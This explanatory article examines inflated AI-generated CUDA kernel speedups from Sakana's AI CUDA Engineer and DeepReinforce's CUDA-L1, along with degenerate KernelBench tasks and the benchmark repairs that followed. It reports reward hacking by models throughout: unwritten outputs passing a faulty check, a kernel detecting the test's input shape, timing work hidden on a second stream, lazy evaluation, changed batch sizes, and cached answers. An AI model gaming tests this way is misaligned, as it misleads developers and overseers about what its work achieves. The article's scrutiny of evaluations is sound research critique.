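David Ha, Sakana's chief executive and one of the paper's authors, told the newspaper Nikkei Asia that he expected gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", based on preliminary results. The news aggregator Techmeme quotes him in *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. Those gains are speedups of 1.1x to 2x, so the top of the range had fallen from 100x to 2x.

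Ha's new range describes typical results, and it agrees with the median speedup that Sakana had published from the start, which was 1.34x (a 34% gain) over all 250 tasks. The launch post had advertised the exceptional results.

### What changed in the paper

The revised paper has no list of changes. Its account of the bug repeats much of the statement, with some differences:

| | Statement on X | Revised paper |
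|---|---|---|
| How often the bug let kernels skip the check | "in a number of cases" | "in a small percentage of cases" |
| What the repaired harness eliminates | "many of such loopholes" | "such loopholes" |
| Other exploits | "novel exploits in the benchmark's tasks" | Models occasionally exploited weak correctness tests |
| Responsibility | An apology for "our oversight" | Thanks to main_horse, and a call for careful human review of generated kernels |

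The paper's version is milder on the first two points. "A small percentage" sounds like less than "a number", and omitting "many" makes the repair sound complete. Lange and colleagues give no count to support either change. Sakana had promised to discuss the effects of reward hacking on its results, but the limitations section covers the bug in one bullet point and does not identify the kernels involved.

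The abstract no longer includes the 381x and 147x claims, and the launch post is no longer at its address. Most of the other summary figures remain, including the 1.52x median speedup and the claimed speedups of at least 50x for diagonal matrices and fused 3D convolutions.

Sakana kept the convolution result, which is hard to reconcile with the statement. One of the kernels behind that result, for the task Conv3d-GroupNorm-Mean, performs no convolution. Sakana had warned on X about this kind of exploit in benchmark tasks, yet the revised abstract presents the result as a genuine improvement in running time. Seven months after the launch, Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, referred to "fake speedups of 50-120x" that kernels had achieved through loopholes in KernelBench.

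### The archive and the leaderboard

Sakana's project page for the archive has no correction notice. Lange and colleagues still advertise the 381x and 147x speedups there and call the archive "verified". Launch coverage and the revised paper both give the archive's size as more than 17,000 kernels. Sakana could have deleted a few hundred faulty kernels without changing that rounded number, but neither the page nor the paper mentions any deletions.

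It is less clear whether the company changed the leaderboard. The following speedups over PyTorch's eager mode come from the launch coverage, the revised paper and the leaderboard. A dash means no figure is available for comparison.

| Task | Launch coverage | Revised paper, table | Revised paper, best in chart | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by a diagonal matrix | about 57x | 56.76x | 54.40x | 54.40x |
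| LayerNorm | – | 7.84x | 8.60x | 8.60x |
| VanillaRNNHidden | 7.02x | 7.02x | 2.91x | – |
| EfficientNetB2 | 1.24x | 2.37x | 2.37x | – |
| LeNet5 | 1.4x | 2.38x | 2.38x | – |

The leaderboard matches the revised charts for the two tasks that can be compared. Sakana may have updated them together, or the leaderboard may have shown these values from the start. Some of the paper's tables seem to contain launch-day numbers. For VanillaRNNHidden, a small recurrent network, the table repeats the 7.02x speedup from the launch, while the chart in the same paper shows less than half that. The speedups for two image classifiers, EfficientNetB2 and LeNet5, are higher in the revision than in the launch coverage. The paper doesn't explain any of these differences.

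The correction also left in place some figures that were open to a different objection. Sakana AI's leaderboard lists its best LayerNorm kernel at 8.60x the speed of PyTorch's eager mode but only 0.70x the speed of torch.compile, so a user could get a faster version from PyTorch's own compiler.

### How many results did the bug affect?

Even if the bug affected only "a small percentage" of kernels, it could have distorted many of the best results. The archive has about 70 kernels labeled correct for each task. Suppose that 1% of these were faulty and that they were spread evenly over the tasks. The chance that a given task has at least one would be

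1 − 0.99^70 ≈ 0.5

About half the tasks would then contain a faulty kernel, and because such kernels skip work, they would often be the fastest on the list. The faults probably clustered, since later kernels copied earlier ones, so fewer tasks would have been affected, but each would have had more faulty kernels. Sakana did not publish how many tasks had a faulty kernel as their best result, which readers needed to know to judge the damage.

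*EvoEngineer* (2025), a paper about another system that evolves CUDA kernels, reports an independent retest of the kernels that Sakana released and a separate attempt to reproduce the AI CUDA Engineer with the bug fixed. The original figures in its comparison match those for KernelBench's Level 1.

| | Sakana's figures | Released kernels, retested | New run with the bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median speedup over eager, all tasks | 1.13x | 0.82x | 1.10x |
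| Median speedup over eager, successes only | 1.52x | 1.66x | 2.94x |
| Successful tasks against eager | 63 | 22 | 49 |
| Median speedup over torch.compile | 2.53x | 1.38x | 1.19x |

On the retest, the typical released kernel was slower than eager mode, and 41 of the 63 successes no longer qualified. *EvoEngineer* attributes the decline to the faulty evaluation script Sakana used to select kernels. A stricter rule may also have contributed, because the retest required a speedup above 1x while Sakana counted a tie with PyTorch as a success. A different GPU or PyTorch version could also have changed the timings. But the stricter rule cannot explain why the median speedup fell, and a loss this large is hard to reconcile with a bug that mattered in only a few cases.

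The first column also shows how little Sakana revised. Its revised paper presents those numbers as current results, while *EvoEngineer* labels them as affected by reward hacking and includes them only for reference. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) screened the kernels in Sakana's archive for ones that gamed the test before comparing them with its own.

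The new run's results were more favorable to the system itself. With a repaired harness, the system still beat eager mode on 49 tasks, and its median gain over all tasks was 10%, the bottom of Ha's range.

### Whether "cheating" is the right word

A model would have cheated, in the ordinary sense, if it had known that PyTorch's answer might still be in memory and had deliberately left its output unwritten. Sakana published no evidence of that. The prompts that Lange and colleagues describe do not include the harness's code, and without seeing it, a model would have had trouble deliberately exploiting a flaw in it. The model might have guessed how such a harness usually works, but an accident is the simpler explanation, because leaving part of an output unwritten is an easy mistake to make in CUDA.

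The search favored kernels that passed the test and ran fastest, so it could have turned such a mistake into a record speedup without any intent to cheat. A program that edited kernels at random would have kept the same mistake if one of its edits had produced it.

GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which checks for the test's input shape, is a better candidate for being called cheating than a kernel that leaves output unwritten. The shape check is hard to explain except as a way to pass the test, while unwritten output could be either a mistake or a deliberate trick.

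Sakana worded its claim more carefully than some retellings did. The company attributed the exploit to "the system", which includes the search, and put "cheat" in quotation marks. Read that way, the claim is accurate and matches the usual meaning of reward hacking, which does not require intent.

Critics objected mainly that the wording was generous to Sakana because it blamed the language model for a fault in the company's own tests. They thought "novel exploits" was a flattering name for kernels that filled the whole output with one constant value and passed because the test was too weak to reject them. That description could make a measurement failure look like evidence of the AI's ingenuity, which suited a company promoting automated discovery.

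Shane Gu was harsher in a post reproduced on Scrapbox. He dismissed the work as a "prompt paper" that only called other companies' models, and doubted that a company unable to do basic evaluation could develop products. But the developer kyo_takano objected to people calling the paper a joke or a malicious lie because of a mistake.

Nothing in the published record supports the charge that Sakana lied, but the critics are right to hold the company responsible. Sakana, not the language models, chose the harness and decided which results to advertise, and it had seen kernels reuse PyTorch's output before the launch.

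Better checks were also feasible. METR had filtered or modified KernelBench's weaker tasks and replaced its timing method with a standard tool. The whole project took about four engineer-weeks. Lange and colleagues cite this work and say they used the tasks "as-is" to allow simple comparison with KernelBench's own results. That is a fair reason to keep weak tasks in a benchmark score, but it does not justify using them to advertise speedups on common operations.

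Sakana took its tasks from KernelBench, so some of the blame belongs there. The benchmark's creators at Stanford later added checks of their own. Sakana was also right that automated search makes this kind of failure more likely. But a team that generates more than 30,000 kernels has more reason to test its harness first, and Sakana later repaired the harness to fix the problem.

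## Why did some fifty-fold speedups remain after the bug was fixed?

Some of Sakana's largest speedups remained because they came from degenerate tasks, not from the memory bug. Degenerate tasks are benchmark tasks whose answer is constant or nearly constant, or whose PyTorch program does a lot of needless work. A kernel can skip the unnecessary work and still return the right numbers, so it passes even a repaired harness. All four tasks with speedups of 10x or more in the charts of Sakana's revised February paper are degenerate.

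### Multiplying by a diagonal matrix

KernelBench's diagonal matrix task supplies the diagonal as a list of 4,096 numbers, and a full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. A kernel only has to scale each row of the full matrix, but the PyTorch program turns the list into a second full matrix and performs an ordinary matrix multiplication.

For two matrices with N rows and N columns, that takes about 2N³ operations, or 137 billion here. Nvidia specifies a peak of about 67 trillion FP32 operations per second for an H100 without Tensor Cores, so the baseline needs at least

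137 billion / 67 trillion per second ≈ 2.05 milliseconds

Scaling the rows takes only one multiplication per number, about 17 million in total. The kernel spends nearly all its time moving data, because it has to read the full matrix once and write the result once. At four bytes per number, that makes 134 MB of traffic. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 TB per second, so the kernel needs at least

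134 MB / 3.35 TB per second ≈ 0.04 milliseconds

The ratio of the two times is about 51. Sakana's September 2025 follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, reports a speedup of 51.159x for this task. The close match is partly luck, since neither program reaches the hardware's peak. But the estimate shows that a speedup of about 50x is physically possible here, unlike the 147x that Sakana had claimed for triangular matrices.

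The speedup also depends on the matrix size, N. The baseline's arithmetic grows with N³ and the necessary memory traffic with N², so the estimated speedup grows with N. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the same estimate gives about 102x. If the baseline used TF32 at its full eightfold speed, the estimate for the original matrix size would fall to about 6x.

A PyTorch user could get almost the same gain without writing any CUDA. PyTorch can multiply each row by its number directly through broadcasting, and the September paper attributes the large speedup to the baseline not doing this. A baseline with broadcasting would move about as much data as the kernel, so the speedup would be around 1x.

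The published kernel also appears to have a fault that KernelBench could not reveal, because the benchmark tests only one matrix size. The kernel divides the matrix into tiles of 8 rows and 128 columns, and 4,096 is divisible by both. When a matrix does not divide evenly into tiles, some threads at the edges have no number to compute, but the code makes them write a zero anyway. In a matrix with 100 columns, each row would have 28 such threads. Because the rows are stored one after another, their zeros could overwrite the first 28 numbers of the next row. Scaling the rows is valid for every size, so the fault is in how this code handles the edges.

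### A softmax over one number

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. It divides the exponential of each number by the sum of all the exponentials. If the list contains only one number, x, the result is

e^x / e^x = 1

One Level 2 task applies a three-dimensional transposed convolution and averages the result over its channels, which leaves a single channel. It then adds a bias and takes the softmax over that one channel, which gives 1 at every position. Finally, it applies tanh and multiplies by a fixed scale, so every output equals tanh(1), or about 0.76, times that scale, regardless of the convolution's result.

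Sakana's system used this shortcut in both runs, for the 84x speedup in February and a 124x speedup in the September paper.

The source code of the 124x kernel includes a convolution, which loops over the inputs and weights and adds up the products. The code then computes the mean but never uses it, since the softmax of a single value is always 1.0, according to a comment in the code. Compilers normally remove calculations whose results are never used, so the compiled program probably contains no convolution. A reviewer who only checked the source code for a convolution would miss this.

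The kernel gives the correct answer for any ordinary input and any weights. The problem is the task, which no engineer would have a reason to run. Level 2 tasks combine operations at random, so the operations can easily cancel each other out.

### The mean of a normalized output

A third task applies a convolution and group normalization, then averages everything. Group normalization divides the channels into groups and rescales the numbers in each group:

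y = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Each channel has its own weight γ and bias β, which training adjusts. PyTorch initializes every γ to 1 and every β to 0.

Within each group, the differences from the mean add up to zero, so if every γ is 1, the average output equals the average β, whatever the input. Sakana's 112x kernel could therefore skip the convolution and average the bias values.

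The shortcut stops working once training changes the weights. Suppose a group has two channels with one number each, 1 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so they become −1 and 1. The table shows the average output if every β is 0:

| Input | Average with weights 1 and 1 | Average with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

If the γ values are unequal, the output depends on the input, and a kernel that ignores the input gives the wrong result. KernelBench cannot detect this error because it always tests newly created networks, in which every γ is 1. A new random seed changes the convolution weights but not γ.

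Zhang and colleagues describe this task's output as zero "regardless of input data or weights". This holds for any convolution weights, but not for all normalization weights. They checked all 250 tasks by running each PyTorch program with three random seeds and four kinds of input, none of which changes the normalization weight γ.

They also identified two other Level 2 tasks that always return zero, whatever the weights. One reduces each row to its largest number and then subtracts the mean of that single number. The other replaces all positive numbers with zero and then all negative numbers with zero.

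GPT-5.5 recognized all three tasks and returned zeros directly, with speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. The baselines took 1.54, 0.386 and 4.27 milliseconds, so its replacements took about 0.01 to 0.02 milliseconds each. The speedups differ mostly because the baselines took different amounts of time.

A degenerate task produces a huge speedup only if the model's kernel uses the shortcut. On the task that removes the positive numbers and then the negative ones, GPT-5.5 reached a 235x speedup, but a kernel from Sakana's February system only matched PyTorch's speed.

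### Which shortcuts are legitimate?

A shortcut is a legitimate optimization if it gives the right answer for any input and weights a user might supply. Its usefulness depends on whether anyone would run the original program.

| Shortcut | When it is correct | Useful outside the benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| Scale rows instead of multiplying by a full diagonal matrix | Always | Yes, if someone wrote the wasteful version |
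| Add up the weights first when only the sum of a matrix product matters | Always | Yes, if someone wrote the wasteful version |
| Return a constant for a softmax over one number | Always | No, because the original has no use |
| Ignore the input to a normalized mean | Only while the normalization weights are equal | No |
| Return the input unchanged as its own ReLU | Only if no input is negative | No |
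| Return the typical value of a loss function | Only on random test data | No |

Adding up the weights first explains the fourth of Sakana's largest February speedups, 21x on a task that multiplies matrices and then sums each row of the result. Suppose the input is (1, 2) and the weights for two outputs are (3, 4) and (5, 6). The ordinary method computes outputs of 11 and 17 and adds them to get 28. Adding the weights first gives (8, 10), and 1 × 8 + 2 × 10 is also 28. With thousands of outputs, this replaces a full matrix multiplication with a much smaller calculation. The task's remaining steps take maxima, averages and similar summaries of a single number, which leave it unchanged.

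Zhang and colleagues kept this task and two similar ones in their benchmark because the output still depends on the input. They removed only the three tasks that always return zero. That distinction is reasonable for deciding whether a kernel is correct, but the speedups on the tasks they kept still come mainly from algebra. Finding such a simplification is useful. PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile, did not find the one for diagonal matrices, and Sakana's February kernel for that task ran 58 times faster than the compiled version. However, such a speedup is weak evidence of how well the model can write GPU code.

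The loss function shortcut is harder to recognize. Suppose a task computes the mean squared difference between two lists of 500,000 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The answer almost always lies between 1.98 and 2.02. A kernel that returned 2 without reading either list would pass under KernelBench's tolerance, but it would be useless for training a model, where the loss has to reflect the data.

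Zhang and colleagues defend kernels that work for only one input size, because engineers routinely tune kernels to known sizes. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop over exactly 64 channels. The fixed number let the compiler write out every step in advance and keep the intermediate values in registers, and the kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Such a kernel is safe if it rejects other sizes. Sakana's kernel for diagonal matrices checks that its two inputs match, but not that the matrix divides evenly into the kernel's tiles.

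### What METR had already removed

METR had described many of these problems in its study of February 14, 2025, before Sakana's announcement. Its staff removed tasks from KernelBench for three reasons:

- All outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, so rounding errors could hide a wrong answer. A softmax over 10,000 numbers, for example, gives results that average 0.0001, and a kernel that returned only zeros would usually pass.
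- The outputs barely changed from one random seed to another, so a kernel could return a stored answer.
- The outputs were too uniform along one of their dimensions, which made the task unrealistically easy.

These rules caught tasks that reduce to a constant, such as the mean of a softmax. The outputs of a softmax add up to 1, so their mean depends only on how many there are. The rules also caught tasks that use activation functions outside their useful range. If x lies between 0 and 1, the ReLU of x − 2 is always zero.

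METR repaired some tasks by varying the weights or the spread of the inputs. It also changed recurrent networks that kept their internal state between calls so that they received the state as an input. It removed 45 of the 250 tasks and added 14 harder ones based on recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.

METR's speedups were much smaller than Sakana's. The average was about 2x at best, the largest was 30x, and only 5.4% of tasks reached 6.5x. METR also discarded 17 solutions that used several streams, because it could not time them reliably.

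METR's rules covered only the outputs, so they could not catch every degenerate task. Multiplication by a diagonal matrix passes every rule because its output varies with the input. METR acknowledged that some of the remaining tasks were probably flawed, and that beating KernelBench's simple PyTorch programs is much easier than beating optimized CUDA code.

### Sakana's list of compromised tasks

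In the September paper, Sakana applied similar rules to the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2. It also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify PyTorch programs that were inefficient or did redundant work. Together, these checks marked 88 tasks as compromised, 19 in Level 1 and 69 in Level 2.

| Reason | Compromised Level 1 tasks |
|---|---|
| Inefficient baseline | Multiplication of diagonal, symmetric, upper triangular, lower triangular and doubly transposed matrices; RMSNorm; one transposed 2D convolution; MinGPT's version of the GELU activation; reverse and exclusive cumulative sums |
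| Weak or nearly constant output | Softmax; Frobenius, L1 and L2 norms; product reduction; mean squared error, Huber and cosine similarity losses |
| Both | KL divergence loss |

The Level 2 list covers more than two thirds of that level's tasks. It includes the softmax over one number, the normalized mean and the matrix product whose rows are summed. Most of the other entries are short chains of operations, such as a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and ReLU. Across both levels, more than 60 of the 88 listed tasks are there only because Claude judged the baseline inefficient.

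When Sakana excluded the compromised tasks, its average speedup fell from 3.13x to 1.49x. A few kernels had a large effect on the higher figure. If 3.13x is a plain arithmetic mean over 200 tasks, the diagonal matrix and softmax kernels alone contribute 0.87 of it.

These averages come from a new run with newer language models, so they do not correct the figures for the February archive. But the list can also be applied to February's results, and it includes all four tasks with speedups of at least 10x in the revised paper's charts. Without the listed tasks, the largest speedup in those charts is about 9x, for cross-entropy loss, which is below the 10x where the February headline started.

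The list is probably too broad. It includes symmetric, upper triangular and doubly transposed matrices, although the best February speedups Lange and colleagues chart for these tasks are 0.64x, 0.72x and 0.19x. If the new run had similar results, removing these tasks would have raised the average. The list also includes MinGPT's GELU, which Zhang and colleagues present as a model example of a genuine gain. PyTorch runs seven kernels for that formula. GPT-5.5 combined them into one and reached 8.5x.

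Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (*KernelFoundry*, 2026) also found that some of Claude's labels were wrong. They argue that tasks with inefficient baselines can stay in the benchmark because every system has the same chance to exploit them. Filtering tasks only by the output's range, variation and response to the input would keep 223 of them. Their argument works for comparing systems, as long as a few huge speedups do not dominate the average, but it does not justify presenting those speedups as gains on ordinary machine learning code.

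Sakana's numerical rules also failed to flag the task that removes the positive numbers and then the negative ones, even though its output is always zero. That task is on the list only because of Claude's judgment. The drop to 1.49x is good evidence that degenerate tasks had inflated the average, but the exact figure depends on a doubtful list. The figure may understate the system's legitimate gains, because the list also removes useful combinations of operations from the average.

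### The new benchmark

Sakana also introduced a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input sizes, sets of starting weights and random seeds. It accepts output differences of only 0.00001, a thousandth of KernelBench's tolerance, and averages the running time over 2,000 runs. The tasks come from small networks for recognizing handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama. Some tasks cover the backward pass, which the February system had left out.

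Before testing a kernel on a GPU, the new system had language models check it for compilation errors, faulty memory access and wrong numerical results. The models were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time, respectively, on sets of 30 kernels each. For forward passes, this screening raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. It saved GPU time, but none of the three checks tested whether the task itself was degenerate.

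The paper lists these speedups on an H100:

| Operation | Over eager | Over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward pass** | | |
| LayerNorm | 12.52x | 0.18x |
| Llama RMSNorm | 3.93x | 2.39x |
| MNIST convolution, ReLU and pooling | 3.40x | 5.49x |
| MNIST linear layer and ReLU | 2.65x | 5.58x |
| ResNet block | 2.49x | 2.59x |
| MNIST linear layer | 2.21x | 6.16x |
| Llama feed-forward block | 1.00x | 1.02x |
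| MNIST cross-entropy loss | 0.91x | 24.87x |
| **Backward pass** | | |
| MNIST linear layer and ReLU | 1.20x | 1.87x |
| MNIST linear layer | 1.19x | 1.84x |
| MNIST max pooling | 1.14x | 1.09x |
| MNIST cross-entropy loss | 0.97x | 1.98x |

The text of the September paper reports forward-pass speedups of up to 2.5x, but four entries in its table are higher. Sakana says it compared LayerNorm with torch.compile instead of eager mode, which may explain why the text omits the 12.52x entry for LayerNorm, but not why it omits the other three.

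A wasteful baseline can remain even in a stricter benchmark, as it did for LayerNorm. As in February, Sakana's kernel beat eager mode but not torch.compile, which was about 70 times faster than eager mode on this task. For the loss function, the slow baseline was torch.compile instead. The kernel looks 25 times faster than torch.compile but was slower than eager mode.

Sakana's system did not speed up the Llama feed-forward block, which consists mainly of large matrix multiplications. The backward passes improved by at most 20%. Sakana suggests that language models have seen fewer examples of backward kernels, which are also more complex because they have to combine several operations and recompute intermediate results.

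Sakana compared its elaborate search with asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 40 kernels and keeping the best, and the search did not always help. On the forward pass of cross-entropy loss, the simple method reached 1.83x and the full system 0.91x. On LayerNorm, the simple method's 10.91x was close to the full system's 12.52x. But on the MNIST linear layer with ReLU, the full system reached 2.65x and the simple method 0.39x.

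The system had tuned each kernel for speed at a single input size. When Sakana tried other sizes, the ResNet kernel kept its speedup, but the kernels for LayerNorm and for the linear layer with ReLU became less effective. The gains also varied between GPUs. Between the H100 and a consumer RTX 4090, the ResNet speedup over eager mode fell from 2.49x to 1.34x, and that of the linear layer's backward pass fell from 1.19x to 0.87x.

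### Repairs to KernelBench

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created KernelBench, repaired many of its tasks in version 0.1. METR had preferred to remove most weak tasks, but the lab replaced a task only if it could not be fixed. The lab kept some unusual or redundant operations that METR had flagged, if they occur in real programs or test a difficult edge case.

In Level 1, the lab corrected loss functions that had unnecessary dimensions and tasks that shrank their outputs almost to zero. It entirely replaced two tasks, the product reduction and the cosine similarity loss, which are both also on Sakana's list.

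Level 2 needed more work because its operations often canceled each other out. The lab fixed chains that took a softmax after a global mean, enlarged an image and then shrank it again through pooling, or applied a second normalization that had no effect. It also moved some operations to a more sensible place in the chain and restored missing linear layers. In Level 3, recurrent networks now receive their internal state as an input and return it as an output, so nothing carries over from an earlier call. The lab also enlarged many tasks in Levels 1 and 2 that had been too short to time reliably.

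Some degenerate tasks appear to have survived these repairs. Zhang and colleagues found their three constant-zero tasks in 2026, apparently in the enlarged version of the benchmark, because they measured GPT-5.5's false ReLU speedup at 374x. The original ReLU task took 0.013 milliseconds, so a kernel would have had to finish in about 35 nanoseconds to be 374 times faster, far less time than it takes to launch one.

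## What became of the CUDA-L1 speedups announced in July 2025?

In July 2025, five months after Sakana's announcement, a team called DeepReinforce reported that its model CUDA-L1 had sped up the KernelBench tasks by an average of 17.7 times. A later version of the paper put the average at 3.12 times, after the team found that about a third of the generated programs did their work outside the timer's measurement. Several of the largest remaining speedups come from degenerate tasks.

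### How the team trained the model

Sakana had searched for fast kernels by prompting existing language models without changing them. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model in three stages, starting from the openly available DeepSeek-V3.

First, six existing models wrote faster versions of the KernelBench programs. Each model had up to 20 attempts per task and stopped after two that worked. This produced 2,105 working programs, and the team trained DeepSeek-V3 to imitate them. In the second stage, the team had DeepSeek-V3 write its own programs and trained it on the ones that ran and gave the right output, without yet considering speed.

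The third stage was reinforcement learning, which scored the model's attempts by their measured speedup and adjusted the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In what the team calls contrastive reinforcement learning, the prompt also included two earlier programs with their speedups, and the model had to explain why one was faster before writing a new version. The average speedup was 1.36x after the first two stages. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 2.41x, and the contrastive version to 3.12x.

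The training examples came from the same 250 tasks the team reported results on. The average speedups therefore measure how well the process optimized those tasks, and are poor evidence for the claim that the model's skill extends to new kernels.

### The figures before and after

The team measured most of its results on an A100, then ran the same programs on other GPUs. All the speedups below are relative to KernelBench's own PyTorch programs.

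| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| A100, mean | 17.7x | 3.12x |
| A100, median | 1.81x | 1.42x |
| A100, maximum | 449x | 120x |
| H100, mean | 17.8x | 3.85x |
| H100, maximum | 1,001x | 368x |
| RTX 3090, mean | 19.0x | 2.51x |
| L40, mean | 16.5x | 3.13x |
| H20, mean | 13.9x | 2.38x |

The mean speedup on the A100 fell by more than 80%, but the median fell by only about a fifth, because the false results were concentrated in a minority of the tasks.

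The old and new figures are both still online. The *CUDA-L1* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and papers, shows the original abstract with its 17.7x average, but the authors give 3.12x in a comment below it. The ICLR conference accepted the paper for 2026, and its listing has the lower figures. The project page, DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025), also has the lower figures, although it is dated July 21, 2025. The team probably updated the page without changing the date.

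Even the corrected figures are sensitive to single kernels. The authors' comment on Hugging Face gives an average of 2.39x on the H100, while the later paper gives 3.85x. For the L40 and the H20, the two sources agree to within 0.01. Leaving the 368x result out of the paper's H100 average gives

(250 × 3.85 − 368) / 249 ≈ 2.39

so one kernel probably accounts for the whole difference. The same programs reached at most 120x on the A100, and the paper does not explain why the maximum tripled on the newer card.

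Some text in the later paper also seems to predate the correction. Li and colleagues write that their main method sped up 96% of the tasks, but their table lists 226 of 250, or 90%.

The paper's discussion of reward hacking gives the main reason for the lower average. Li and colleagues report that 82 of the 250 programs exploited a fault in the timing code "in our initial implementation", which led to an overall speedup of 18x. The project page calls the 18x speedups "entirely fake". The 18x figure is almost certainly the 17.7x from the first version, but in this passage Li and colleagues describe the exploit as a problem they met during early training and do not mention that they had published a nearly identical number as their main result.

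### The exploits that the authors disclosed

The timing fault involved streams, the queues in which a GPU runs its work. KernelBench put its start and stop marks on the main stream. A program that sent its calculation to a second stream left the main one almost empty, so the timer stopped while the calculation was still running. If the original and new programs both take 2 milliseconds, but the timer records only the 0.1 milliseconds the new one takes to hand over its work, the measured speedup is 20x. KernelBench waited for every stream to finish after the stop mark, so the output could still be correct.

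If the other 168 programs averaged 3.12x, the 82 with the exploit must have averaged about 48x to bring the overall average to 18x. The team changed the timing code so that the main stream waits for the others before recording the stop time. The published code adds this wait only when the harness detects that a program has opened new streams, so the fix depends on detecting all of them.

GitHub users found another exploit, which the paper calls lazy evaluation. The program returns an object that looks like a finished matrix but contains only the two inputs. The multiplication happens when the correctness test reads the object, after the timer has stopped. The harness now rejects any output that is not a standard PyTorch tensor with its own allocated memory.

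Some programs changed the task's settings, such as the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). Reducing a batch from 128 to 16 leaves an eighth of the work, so comparing it with the full-size baseline could give a speedup of 8x without any change to the calculation itself. The team added a rule to the prompt against changing the settings.

Other programs saved their results and looked them up by the memory address of the input. A timing test normally repeats a task on the same input, so every run after the first takes almost no time. But a new input can be stored at an old address, and the program then returns the wrong answer. Most such programs fail the correctness test, but a few pass because their outputs vary so little that the old answer is within the tolerance. The team again added a rule to the prompt, this time forbidding the model to reuse earlier results.

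The team also added general defenses during training. When a score rose sharply, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, checked the code for exploits, using a prompt that included the three most similar known cases. It detected just over 60% of exploits. The team also limited how much an unusually high score could influence training, which reduced the reward for a false 100x speedup but did not eliminate it.

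### What outsiders found

An AI engineer or enthusiast whose name the Hugging Face page does not give wrote there that several people had tested the released programs independently. They found "severe benchmarking errors and poor baselines" in every problem they examined. The complaints included:

- The timer did not wait for work on other streams.
- Some programs saved results during the warm-up and passed the test with them, but gave wrong answers afterwards.
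- The harness did not clear the GPU's cache, its fast temporary storage, between runs, so later runs could find their data already there.
- Some programs switched on faster PyTorch settings or used CUDA Graphs, while the baseline did not.
- Some contained no new CUDA code and only called PyTorch's own functions.

CUDA Graphs is an Nvidia feature that records a series of kernel launches and replays them together, which saves the time of launching each one separately. PyTorch users can turn it on for ordinary code. The commenter argued that a fair test would use it for both the generated code and the baseline or for neither, and that such settings usually explained speedups of up to about 3x.

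The commenter retested five randomly chosen problems after fixing the timing and removing CUDA Graphs and the special settings, and none reached a 1.5x speedup. Five is a small sample, but the result is hard to reconcile with the median of 1.81x in the first version of the paper. If that median were correct, the chance of drawing five kernels below 1.5x would be at most about 1 in 32. The result conflicts less with the corrected median of 1.42x, especially since the retest removed optimizations that the paper still counts.

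The authors replied that they had fixed the synchronization problem, added comparisons with torch.compile and CUDA Graphs, and released KernelBench programs that use CUDA Graphs. They did not mention the PyTorch settings or the uncleared cache in that list. Their introductory comment, above the criticism, already gives the 3.12x average, so they had probably begun to correct the figures before this exchange. It is unclear whether the team or outsiders noticed the stream exploit first.

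The new comparisons support the complaint about CUDA Graphs. When the baseline also uses CUDA Graphs, the median speedup falls from 1.42x to 1.20x, and CUDA-L1 is faster on 147 of the 229 tasks that the team could convert. On full networks, the median speedup is 1.08x.

One of the paper's own examples shows the same thing. CUDA-L1 sped up an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, by 3.4x. Li and colleagues tested each of its three optimizations separately and found that without CUDA Graphs, the program was no faster than the original. In the code on DeepReinforce's project page, the original program returns the network's internal state, while the optimized one returns its final output. The team may have copied the wrong original onto the page, since the two results have different shapes and any comparison would have caught the mismatch.

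### What is left in the 3.12x average

The corrected average still depends heavily on a few tasks. The ten largest speedups in the later paper add up to 334, out of a total of 780 for all 250 tasks. The other 240 tasks average 1.86x.

At least four of those ten tasks are degenerate. The 120x result is for the task that removes the positive numbers and then the negative ones, so its output is always zero. The 31x result is for another task that always outputs zero. CUDA-L1 reached 14.5x on a task that takes a softmax after a mean. It reached 64x on the diagonal matrix task by broadcasting, which takes one line of ordinary PyTorch and no new CUDA code.

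Li and colleagues present the 120x result as evidence that reinforcement learning can find solutions that human developers might overlook. Their measurements suggest a less impressive explanation. Skipping the calculation gave a 29x speedup on its own, and most of the rest came from preparing a block of zeros in advance and returning it on every call, which left hardly any work to time. This is hard to reconcile with the team's own prompt, which requires the code to "execute fully on each run".

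The paper also seems to give the wrong task number. It attributes the result to Level 2's task 38, which ends with a softmax and a multiplication, but the explanation and the project page's code both match task 83.

Another of the ten, a multiplication of symmetric matrices, has a speedup of 14.4x. Symmetry does not let a program skip any multiplications in the ordinary method, and TF32 could account for a factor of only eight. The program may have used 16-bit numbers, since Li and colleagues list "numerical approximation" among the techniques their model discovered, or the measurement may still contain an error.

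### Why the team's checks missed the stream exploit

Li and colleagues knew of Sakana's work, since they cite its KernelBench results. But Sakana's memory bug had let incorrect kernels pass the correctness test, while the stream exploit produced false timings, so a team that guarded against the first fault could easily miss the second.

Many of CUDA-L1's checks also tested the output. The team compared each program with the original on 1,000 random inputs, because it considered KernelBench's five too few. This makes it harder for a program to pass with a saved or incomplete answer, but one that runs on a second stream can still give the right answer every time.

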